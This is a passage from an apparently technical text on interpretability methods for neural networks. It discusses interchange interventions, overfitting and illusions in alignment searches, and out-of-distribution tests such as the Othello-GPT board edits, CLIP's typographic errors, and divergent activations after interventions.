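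Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing a sentence with whichever of two names has not been repeated. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 encode whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this information to pick the other name. It found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the two groups of heads. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find one direction for the name order in this MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after the layer.

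Their prompts came in pairs that differed only in the order of the names. They measured how much of the logit gap between the right and the wrong name a swap removed. At 100 percent the network has no preference on average, and above that it tends to prefer the wrong name, as the causal model predicts. They also split each direction into a part that affects later computation and a part that doesn't. For the MLP, the part with no effect lies in the directions that the output matrix maps to zero, which make up at least three quarters of the neuron space. For the residual stream, they approximated the part with an effect by the part that three of the later heads read.

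| What the swap copies | MLP neurons: gap removed | MLP neurons: answers flipped | Residual stream: gap removed | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the whole activation | −8 percent | 0.0 percent | 123.6 percent | 54.8 percent |
| the learned direction | 46.7 percent | 4.2 percent | 140.7 percent | 74.8 percent |
| only the part that later computation reads | 13.5 percent | 0.2 percent | 127.5 percent | 63.1 percent |
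| only the part that it ignores | 0 percent | 0.0 percent | 13.9 percent | 0.4 percent |

Swapping one direction in the MLP had a substantial effect, although copying all the neurons slightly increased the network's preference for the right name. Removing the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores eliminated most of the effect, while the same check only slightly reduced the effect of the direction in the residual stream. The test prompts used new names, places and sentence templates, so overfitting doesn't explain the difference. Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so a successful swap there is weak evidence about what the MLP learned.

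### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion" for such directions in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that these directions reflect how a network spreads information over its units, and that a good method should find them.

Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the check also rejects a genuine direction. In the copying network, the third unit does carry *x*. The part of its direction that the output weights read is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. But that result depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues define the check as a swap along the whole line through that part, which requires rescaling the vector to length one. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the loss, but the output is then exactly 5. The misleading direction also gives 5, because the output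 weights read the hidden units along a single line. The check therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network. It is less limited in GPT-2, where the MLP's output matrix can read up to 768 directions.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are arbitrary in the small network, since rotating its hidden layer swaps the roles of the directions. They argue that doing the same in GPT-2 would require mixing the activations of different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

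Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2 percent of the answers, which they would count as finding nothing. When they repeated the experiment, they got an IIA of 4 percent in the MLP and 70 percent in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit gap because several components often share a signal, so one of them can matter without flipping the answer by itself. The gap between the names averaged about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1. Removing 46.7 percent of it would be a real change, lowering the odds to roughly 6 to 1.

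In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of prompts. Wu and colleagues object that this experiment supports only the causal model "return the source's answer", which is true of almost any network, and that a direction trained on one pair is unlikely to work for other facts.

The exchange suggests a simple control, copying the whole component as well. When Makelov and colleagues copied every neuron, any usable information about the order of the names should have had an effect, because the prompts differed only in that order. A null result would be much harder to interpret if the prompts differed in other ways too, since those differences could cancel the effect.

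### Alignment maps that fit almost anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved the result mentioned earlier, that every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it if the map can be any invertible function. The proof needs these further conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
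- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

The result holds because the map can act as a lookup table. Each activation identifies its input, so the map can assign it the value the algorithm would compute for that input. After a swap, the map can send the new combination of values to an activation that produces the predicted output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

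They tested whether gradient descent finds such maps in practice. In one experiment, they trained a small network to compare two pairs of objects and aligned it using three kinds of map: individual neurons, rotations, and an invertible neural network. Rotations gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the earlier ones, while the invertible network gave an IIA close to perfect in all three. But the most complex of these maps also reached an IIA of over 80 percent on a network with random weights, which had not learned the task.

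In a second experiment, they had Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm's one variable recorded the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, but the flexible map aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The largest model began to complete the sentences correctly after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most complex map gave a nearly perfect alignment at every stage of its training.

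These scores come from test pairs that were not used to train the map but were built in the same way as the training pairs. Testing on new pairs of the same kind therefore does not protect a researcher from a map that is too flexible.

One way to make the test informative again is to restrict the map to rotations. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy and came close to 100 percent only after full training. But this restriction misses any variable that the network encodes in another way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex the map may be. They compare this problem to the older debate about probes, in which researchers tried measuring how much a probe could memorise, or reporting its accuracy together with its complexity.

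Philosophers faced the same problem with physical systems. Geiger and colleagues recount in their 2025 paper on computational explanation that, on early accounts, a system implements a computation if some mapping matches the system's states to the computation's states. Many philosophers then concluded from "triviality arguments" that these accounts needed stricter criteria.

One safeguard is to align the same algorithm with an untrained copy of the network, using the same kind of map. If both networks score 100 percent, the map can produce that result without anything the network learned. If the trained network scores 95 percent and the untrained one scores at chance, training must have produced something that the map relies on.

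### Several models passing at once

Even with simple maps, more than one causal model can pass every swap. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possibility. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They looked for explanations in two ways. First, they took two algorithms for XOR, tried every way of assigning the intermediate steps to groups of neurons, and found 159 assignments with an IIA of 100 percent, including some for each algorithm. Second, they searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is deleted. They found 85, with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each of the neurons as logic gates.

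The next table includes their results for other networks of the same shape, trained on various logic gates.

| | Starting from an algorithm | Starting from a circuit |
|---|---|---|
| explanations of the XOR network | 159 | 45,543 |
| median with two neurons per hidden layer | 8 | 38 |
| median with five neurons per hidden layer | 3,700 | 910,000 |
| share of networks with exactly one explanation | under 2 percent | none |

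Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different places. Different places need not conflict, because a network can compute a value in one layer and copy it to the next. The finding that two algorithms pass the tests in one network is more serious. But XOR has only four inputs (apart from the small random noise that Méloux and colleagues added), so there are only 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two possible outputs, and a swap has little chance of refuting an explanation. The number of explanations fell significantly as they trained a network on more gates at once, up to four, so richer tasks may rule out more models.

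A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had the same problem. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output perfectly.

Méloux and colleagues say that having several equally good explanations may not matter if researchers only want to predict and control the network. If researchers want a single explanation, choosing the simplest was not enough to identify one in these experiments. The paper suggests requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including a causal reason for every part it leaves out, and testing it in several independent ways. A researcher with two surviving models can also look for an intervention for which their predictions differ. Until someone finds one, the evidence supports only what the models have in common.

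### A correct model in the wrong place

A search that is too strict leads to the opposite mistake. Wu and colleagues searched for the name-order variable in GPT-2's eighth layer, where earlier work had attributed it mainly to two attention heads.

| Where they aligned the variable | IIA |
|---|---|
| any single head | 0 percent |
| the two heads from earlier work, together | under 20 percent |
| the output of the whole attention layer | about 48 percent |
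| the residual stream after the layer | about 70 percent |

A researcher who tested the heads one at a time would have rejected a causal model that works fairly well. The heads carry the variable together, so copying only one leaves most of the old value in place.

Before rejecting a model, the researcher can therefore keep it fixed and enlarge the location, from a head to a layer to the residual stream. If every location fails, that is evidence against the model or the kind of map, and it can be hard to tell which. In the third layer of the equality network, rotations did poorly, perhaps because the layer encodes the variables non-linearly. The flexible map succeeded there, but this can't confirm the explanation, because that map also did well on random weights.

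### Sorting inputs by which swaps succeed

Many real results lie between these extremes, with an IIA well above chance and well below 100 percent. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use the pattern of successes and failures to improve the causal model. Their method has these steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that ordinary mistakes don't count against the model.
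2. Find the best alignment for a variable, for example with DAS.
3. Run the swap in both directions for every pair of inputs, and connect two inputs if both swaps succeed.
4. Search for a large group in which at least 98 percent of the pairs are connected, and put the other inputs in a second group.
5. Look for what distinguishes the groups, and train a classifier to predict the group of a new input.

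Geiger and colleagues used an earlier form of this idea in 2021, when they searched for the largest set of examples in which every pair passed. Li and colleagues add the classifier and use the groups to find missing variables.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the formula (A and B) or C from the start of this section. The input has six tokens. A and B each state that two particular tokens differ, and C states that the remaining two are equal. The network reached 99.7 percent accuracy. They then started with a causal model with no intermediate variables, only the final answer. DAS found the answer almost perfectly at the end of the prompt, as expected, but it also found an earlier location, in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78.

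When they sorted the inputs into two groups, the conjunction D was false throughout one and true throughout the other. When D is false, the answer equals C, so a location that carries only C appears to carry the answer. The next table shows what such a location should score if each condition is true half the time.

| D in the base | D in the source | Share of swaps | Swaps that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
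| false | false | 56.25 percent | all |
| true | true | 6.25 percent | all |
| false | true | 18.75 percent | half |
| true | false | 18.75 percent | half |

The total is 81 percent, close to the 78 percent that Li and colleagues measured. A location with no effect would score 53 percent. Swaps within the group where D is true cannot fail, because every answer there is "true". So the useful evidence comes from the group where D is false, in which C varies, and from the failures of swaps between the groups.

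The split suggests replacing the final answer with two variables, C and D. Li and colleagues then searched for D and found it almost perfectly at one location in layer 7 and less clearly at an earlier one in layer 5. Sorting the inputs again at the layer 5 location produced a group in which A was always false. D is then always false too, so swaps within this group should change nothing and are weak evidence. A separate search supports the conclusion better, because it found A itself at the layer 5 location and C at the location where the procedure had started.

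Two rounds led from a model with only an output to one in which A and B produce D, and C and D produce the answer. Li and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't use the equivalent formula (A or C) and (B or C). Finding D is good evidence for this, since the rival formula has no such variable. But their alignment searches covered only the variables of the formula that contains D. The XOR networks show that the rival's variables could also have passed, so the conclusion would be stronger if a search for "A or C" and "B or C" found neither.

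### Where a position variable works

Li and colleagues next studied how Gemma 2 2B finds an item in a list. The prompt contains ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asks who filled a particular container. The hypothesis is that the network first finds the position of the right statement and then looks up the person there. They tested this with swaps on 512 prompts, copying the whole residual stream at the last token in layer 15.

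Only 24 percent of the pairs passed in both directions. The group that passed consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, while questions about the fourth to ninth made up most of the rest. A classifier that used only the statement's position selected prompts with an IIA of 90 percent, and one that used sparse autoencoder features selected prompts with an IIA of 98 percent.

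Earlier work had already found by hand that the hypothesis fails in the middle of the list, so this result is more a test of the method than a new finding about Gemma. Swaps within the successful group are informative because copying the state for the first position into a question about the last should change the answer. A researcher can therefore keep the position variable for the ends of the list and look for a different mechanism in the middle.

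### A language variable that mostly fails

The third test was on the language attribute of cities in the RAVEL benchmark, with the version of DAS that also learns to leave other attributes unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B, the alignment that DAS learned had an IIA of only 14.3 percent on new pairs, and about 10 percent of the pairs passed in both directions. Li and colleagues found a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98 percent. The remaining cities formed a third group with a very low IIA.

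Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few large languages but doesn't represent language in general. The 98 percent is weak evidence even for the narrower claim, because every swap within the English group replaces "English" with "English", so a subspace with no effect would also pass. The failures between groups are more useful, since they show that copying the subspace doesn't reliably change the language. IIA within a group means little unless the variable takes several values there.

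### Different models for different inputs

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines an operation that combines several of these partially successful models into one. The input determines which intermediate variables the combined model uses, and for some inputs it may use none.

A model without intermediate variables is trivially faithful because it includes nothing about the network's interior. The paper therefore reports both faithfulness, which is how well the combined model predicts the results of the swaps, and strength, which is the number of inputs that the model assigns to a part with internal structure. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and on 400 of 1,000 inputs the results of the swaps fit a model that first adds *a* and *b*. On another 300, they fit a model that first adds *b* and *c*. At the same faithfulness, the combined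 model has a strength of 700, compared with 400 for the better single model. In experiments with GPT-2 Small on arithmetic and Boolean logic, combined models were stronger than single ones at every level of faithfulness.

The combination is more useful as an explanation if the researcher can state which inputs belong to which part. Anyone can apply a rule such as "the position variable works for the first three statements and the last" to a new prompt, but a list of 400 inputs that happened to fit gives no prediction for any other input.

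### Refining until the model fits

Each refinement is another chance to overfit the sample. In the extreme case, every input has its own group, so base and source are always the same input, and the IIA is 100 percent for any causal model that gives the right answers.

Chance alone rarely produces large groups, though. If 24 percent of the pairs among Li and colleagues' 512 prompts passed at random, the largest group in which every pair passed would contain only about seven or eight prompts. A much larger group must reflect some structure in the network or the task. The greater danger is the researcher's choices, such as which of many locations to report, how many groups to allow, and how to describe a group after seeing its members.

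The main remedy is to test the finished model on pairs not used to build it. The researcher should split the inputs, not just the pairs, because otherwise the same input can appear in both sets. Splitting 1,000 inputs 80 to 20 gives 640,000 pairs for finding the alignment and the groups, and 40,000 pairs in which both inputs are new. The other 320,000 pairs combine an old input with a new one and are a weaker test.

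Li and colleagues split their data in these proportions and used the classifier to test whether the groups carry over to new inputs. In the language task, it predicted a new city's group correctly 90 percent of the time. Makelov and colleagues went further and changed the names, objects, places and templates in the test set, after finding that DAS can overfit when its training prompts contain only a few names.

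Test inputs no longer provide an independent test once the researcher has used them to decide on the next refinement, so each round needs new ones. Reporting what share of the inputs the causal model covers also helps, since an IIA of 98 percent on a tenth of the inputs is a different result from 90 percent on all of them.

Testing on new pairs protects against overfitting but not against the other errors. The dormant pathway in GPT-2 still had its effect on prompts with new names and templates, and the flexible maps scored perfectly on new pairs in untrained networks. Comparison with a copy of the whole component exposed the first error, and comparison with an untrained network exposed the second.

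## Interventions outside the training distribution as stronger tests

Two causal models can make the same predictions for every swap between familiar inputs, so a researcher often has to put the network in a situation that its training data would not produce to tell them apart. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compare the problem to two iron filings that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet because only one is magnetised.

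### What one success is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours a hypothesis over a rival. It is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

In an invented example, a researcher gives a hypothesis a 20 percent chance of being true and considers only one rival. Both predict the same output for a familiar swap, but only the hypothesis predicts a particular output for a risky swap.

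| | Familiar swap | Risky swap |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the predicted output if the hypothesis is true | 90 percent | 80 percent |
| Probability of the same output if the rival is true | 85 percent | 2 percent |
| Likelihood ratio of a success | 1.06 | 40 |
| Chance that the hypothesis is true after a success | 20.9 percent | 90.9 percent |
| Chance that the hypothesis is true after a failure | 14.3 percent | 4.9 percent |

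It would take 65 independent familiar successes in a row to match the evidence from one risky success, and swaps on similar prompts with the same alignment are rarely independent. Philosophers of science call a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. A new input doesn't make a test severe by itself, because rival hypotheses may predict the same output for it.

Researchers have moved different things outside the training data:

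| What is new to the network | Example | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| the input | random tokens, repeated | the token that came next the first time |
| the internal state | an Othello board that no game can reach | the legal moves on that board |
| the combination of a state and a task | a sum copied into a question about months | the month with that number |
| a component | curve detectors built by hand | the responses of the trained ones |
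| the input, chosen to cause a mistake | an apple labelled "iPod" | the answer "iPod" |

The single-frequency swaps proposed for the modular-addition network would also create a new internal state. Feucht and colleagues ran a test of this kind with sums and months in Llama 3.1 8B, where rotation around the month circle gave no reason to expect the month that appeared.

### Repeated random tokens

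A language model tends to predict "sat" after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". It may have copied the word that followed "cat" earlier in the text, or it may have learned in training that "sat" often follows "cat". Both mechanisms usually lead to the same prediction on ordinary text.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in small networks continue a repeated sequence. The head in the earlier layer copies information about the previous token into each position. The later one, the induction head, uses this to find the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and raises its logit. The rule doesn't depend on which tokens are involved, so it should also work on text that no person would write.

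Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence, and it must raise that token's logit. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses such prompts partly because knowing which words go together doesn't help predict the repeated tokens.

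*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) applied the test to Llama 3 8B. It repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens four times and measured how much each head attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token. About 3 percent of the heads scored 0.3 or higher, and some reached 0.98, compared with about 0.016 for a head that spread its attention evenly. This is good evidence that Llama has heads that match patterns regardless of their content. The score doesn't test the second half of the definition, because it measures only where a head attends, not what it writes.

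Olsson and colleagues also claim more broadly that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they define as the drop in loss on later tokens in a text. Because tests on random tokens can't establish this, they rely on other evidence, including more than 50,000 ablations of heads across 34 transformers. They rate the evidence as strong and causal for small networks without MLPs, but as medium and correlational for large models.

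### Othello boards that no game can reach

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time.

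To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02 percent. This rules out a list of memorised games as the explanation, but it is weaker evidence that the network tracks the board. Different openings can lead to the same position, and rules of thumb about recent moves might also work in the omitted games.

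The causal model has one variable per square, with the value black, white or empty. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the mechanism researchers have proposed, in which the network first updates its record of the board and then computes the legal moves from it.

Li and colleagues tested this by editing the record. They had trained a probe with one hidden layer to read each square from the activation at the last move. To change a square, they adjusted the activation by gradient descent,

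x_new = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L is the gap between the board that the probe reads and the board they wanted, and α is the step size. They repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth on, because later layers otherwise draw on unedited information and partly undo the change.

Li and colleagues compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's top N predictions. They counted the illegal moves among the predictions and the legal moves missing from them. They ran 1,000 edits to boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 to boards that it can't.

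| Edited board | Average errors if the network ignored the edit | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| reachable | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Each wrong move counts as two errors, because the network includes an illegal move and leaves out a legal one. An average error of 0.06 therefore means that at most 30 of the 1,000 unreachable boards produced any error. A network that continued games from memory would have no game to continue from such a board, so the result is strong evidence against that explanation.

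But the edit relied on a flexible probe, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the probe rather than the network may have computed the board state. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this worry. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white had never exceeded about 75 percent accuracy, but a linear probe for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99.6 percent.

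Researchers could then edit a square by adding one fixed vector to the residual stream in each layer. Changing a disc's owner left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Removing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73. Removing a disc always creates an impossible state, because each move adds one disc and none ever leaves the board. Adding a vector gives the researcher fewer ways to force the right answer than several steps of gradient descent, so these results are better evidence for the same causal model.

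The edit still acts on several layers at once. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that editing a single layer also had some effect, and suggests that several layers build the board and use it at the same time. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) tested a single-layer version. A causal model that places the whole board in one layer is probably too simple.

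The model is also incomplete because, from about the middle of the game, the network often gets the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it gets the full board right. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules are enough once few squares are empty. Their edits still worked on 1,000 late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network's representation of the board still affects its output there, even though it may not need the whole board.

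Later work has mostly broadened the finding. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) evaluated seven language models on Othello and reported up to 99 percent accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision. They call this considerably stronger evidence for the hypothesis. It extends the result to other architectures, but matching features on ordinary games is not a strong test of whether a network uses them.

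A second version of Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues had trained on championship games, failed a harder test when Vafa and colleagues later examined it. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts that this version accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. If the board determined the network's answers, the opening would make no difference. The network also produced mostly invalid games when Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones. The version trained on random games did not have this problem.

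### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

A researcher who understands a component should be able to build a working copy from a description of it alone. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Curve Circuits* with InceptionV1, an image classifier. Ten of its neurons respond to curves, each at a different orientation. In their account, the first layer detects edges, the next layers combine these into short lines and then into longer lines and slight curves, and the last step combines those into full curves. A line detector excites a curve detector where the line is tangent to the curve.

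One of the researchers wrote a small program that used this description to set the roughly 50,000 parameters of a five-layer network, without looking up the trained values. The ten detectors are nearly rotated copies of each other, so the same method produces all of them. Cammarata and colleagues showed both networks synthetic curves, and the artificial neurons responded much like the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations.

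The copy would probably have failed if the description had left out an essential step. Its success shows that the algorithm can produce these responses, but the evidence that InceptionV1 uses the algorithm comes from the trained weights. The copy was also less robust to colours and textures than the original, which indicates that the description lacks whatever makes the original robust to them. The ten neurons may not have been the whole family, since Gorton (2024) found additional curve detectors by applying sparse autoencoders to the same network.

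A stricter test is to put the rebuilt component back into the network and check the final answers, as when fitted polynomials replaced the neurons of the modular-addition network.

### Mistakes predicted from a circuit

An explanation can also predict which inputs will make a network fail. The pizza formula, for example, correctly predicted failures on pairs of numbers that lie opposite each other on a circle.

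Goh and colleagues made a similar prediction for CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. In 2021 they found neurons that respond to a concept in several forms, including one that responds to photographs and sketches of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". If later layers respond to the activation in the same way regardless of its cause, a written word should have the same effect as a picture of the thing it names. When a paper label reading "iPod" was attached to a Granny Smith apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty. Stanislav Fort later added handwritten labels with the correct class to a standard set of small images, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37 to 100 percent.

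A classifier that relied only on shape and colour would not make this mistake, so the result is strong evidence that written words affect the answer, but weaker evidence about how they do so. CLIP may detect both the apple and the label but have to choose a single class name in this test. More detailed captions considerably reduced the errors, which fits this explanation. A researcher could test the neurons themselves by copying only their activations from an image of the word into an image of a plain apple.

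The untested idea that interference weights cause some adversarial examples would give similar predictions for language models.

### How an unnatural state misleads

A failure outside the training distribution may mean only that the edit broke the network. A success may come from a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs, like the dormant direction in GPT-2. These problems damage different parts of the evidence, as the invented numbers for the risky swap show:

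| Case | Success if the hypothesis is true | Success if the rival is true | Chance that the hypothesis is true after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no side effects | 80 percent | 2 percent | 90.9 percent | 4.9 percent |
| the edit breaks the network half the time | 40 percent | 2 percent | 83.3 percent | 13.3 percent |
| it also opens an unused pathway | 40 percent | 20 percent | 33.3 percent | 15.8 percent |

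When a network is fragile, the main problem is that researchers can't use a failed prediction to refute the hypothesis. An intervention that activates an unused pathway is worse for anyone hoping to rely on a success, because a successful prediction then can't confirm the hypothesis.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that such states are common. It compared natural and edited activations for three methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and swapping with Boundless DAS. All three moved activations further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other.

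Even ordinary swaps, which copy part of one natural state into another, can produce states outside the natural distribution. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that, with enough swaps, some states leave the original region for every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates.

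Pushing activations outside their natural range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, for example because the next weight matrix maps it to zero. It is also harmless to some claims if only the sign of a value matters and the edit preserves it. Grant and colleagues stress that harm depends on the claim. A change that doesn't affect the output could still mislead a researcher who wants to explain an intermediate layer.

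They illustrate the harmful case with a small circuit that receives four numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₄, and has three hidden units:

- *u*₁ = ReLU(0.75*x*₁ + 0.25*x*₂ + 0.5*x*₄ − 0.5)
- *u*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − 0.5)
- *u*₃ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃ − *x*₄)

The circuit answers "class A" if its units sum to more than zero, and "class B" otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to a B state should change the answer to A.

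| State | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | *u*₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| first B state, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| second B state, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits succeed, but the first works only through *u*₃, which is inactive on every natural state. A researcher who checked only the answers would record a 100 percent success rate.

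The edit can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add a later layer in which a fourth number, set by the context, can trigger a third answer, C. With the natural states, C requires a context value above 1.25, but after the first edit, 0.75 is enough. Tests with context values below 0.75 would not reveal this difference.

### The case for interchange

These results support staying with interchange interventions where possible, even though swaps can leave the natural range. In a swap, every copied value has occurred in some run, and only the combination can be new. For example, copying the first number of (1, 0, 1, 0) into (0, 0, 1, 0) turns the B state into a natural A state. Adding the average difference instead gives a fourth number of −0.5, although that number is always 0 or 1 on real inputs. Swaps also have no strength to tune, whereas Grant and colleagues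 note that some published experiments multiplied feature activations by up to 15, and Feucht and colleagues needed ten times the natural size to steer Llama's number circles.

A severe test doesn't have to create an unnatural internal state. The swap from the question about California's largest city into the Dallas question distinguishes copying the state (California) from copying the answer (Los Angeles), yet the intended combination of California and capital also occurs in ordinary questions. Such swaps are the best first choice. Single-frequency swaps have no natural counterpart, so researchers who use them have to accept the risk of creating an unnatural internal state.

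Grant and colleagues also propose training the alignment so that swapped states stay close to natural ones. They add a penalty for the distance and angle between each swapped state and the average of natural states that have the variable values it should have. In the Alpaca price task, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the IIA.

In an artificial task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues used the penalty alone, applied only to the directions that carry the variables. It reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 0.99 with or without it. Alignments with less divergence also worked better on classes outside their training set, and divergence explained 73 percent of the variation in performance on those classes. These results are encouraging, but the task was simple, and Grant and colleagues caution that lower divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

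### Practical controls

In a dose-response test, the researcher applies the edit at increasing strengths *t* and records where the output changes. In the circuit above, adding *t* times the difference to the first B state flips the answer at *t* = 0.67. The output curve looks ordinary, so the researcher also has to record which units turn on. Unit *u*₃ turns on at 0.67, while the units that detect class A on natural states stay off up to the full dose, *t* = 1. Larger doses can create this problem in states where the full dose doesn't. For the second B state, *u*₃ is off at *t* = 1, turns on above *t* = 1.33, and supplies half of the total at *t* = 2.

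Edits of equal size in other directions show how often the predicted output appears for unrelated reasons. These frequencies give the values for the rival hypothesis's row in the likelihood table. A random direction is too weak a control because it has little effect on later layers. In a space of 512 dimensions, its cosine similarity with any given direction is typically only about 0.04. A fairer control is the difference between the activations on two unrelated inputs, scaled to the same length.

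The researcher should also report how far the edited states lie from natural ones, compared with the distance between two samples of natural states. Grant and colleagues use the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one cloud must move to form the other. A large distance is a warning, but a small distance does not rule out a problem. In the circuit, both edited states lie 0.87 from the nearest natural state, but only one of them uses the hidden unit.

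Impossible inputs can be hard to recognise too. Cao and colleagues gave Othello-GPT games with an illegal move and measured how far the activation moved from one turn to the next. By this measure, a randomly chosen illegal move scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen legal one about 68 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. The best of eight kinds of sparse autoencoder raised this to about 75 percent. They leave testing whether these differences have a causal role to future work.

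Before running an intervention, the researcher should write down the exact output they expect, the outputs that rival hypotheses predict, the strength of the edit and the contexts to test. If Feucht and colleagues had scored their swaps this way, the unexpected echo that turned 14 into 114 would have counted as a failed prediction on the first set of prompts. They could then have added the echo to the causal model and tested the revised model on new prompts.
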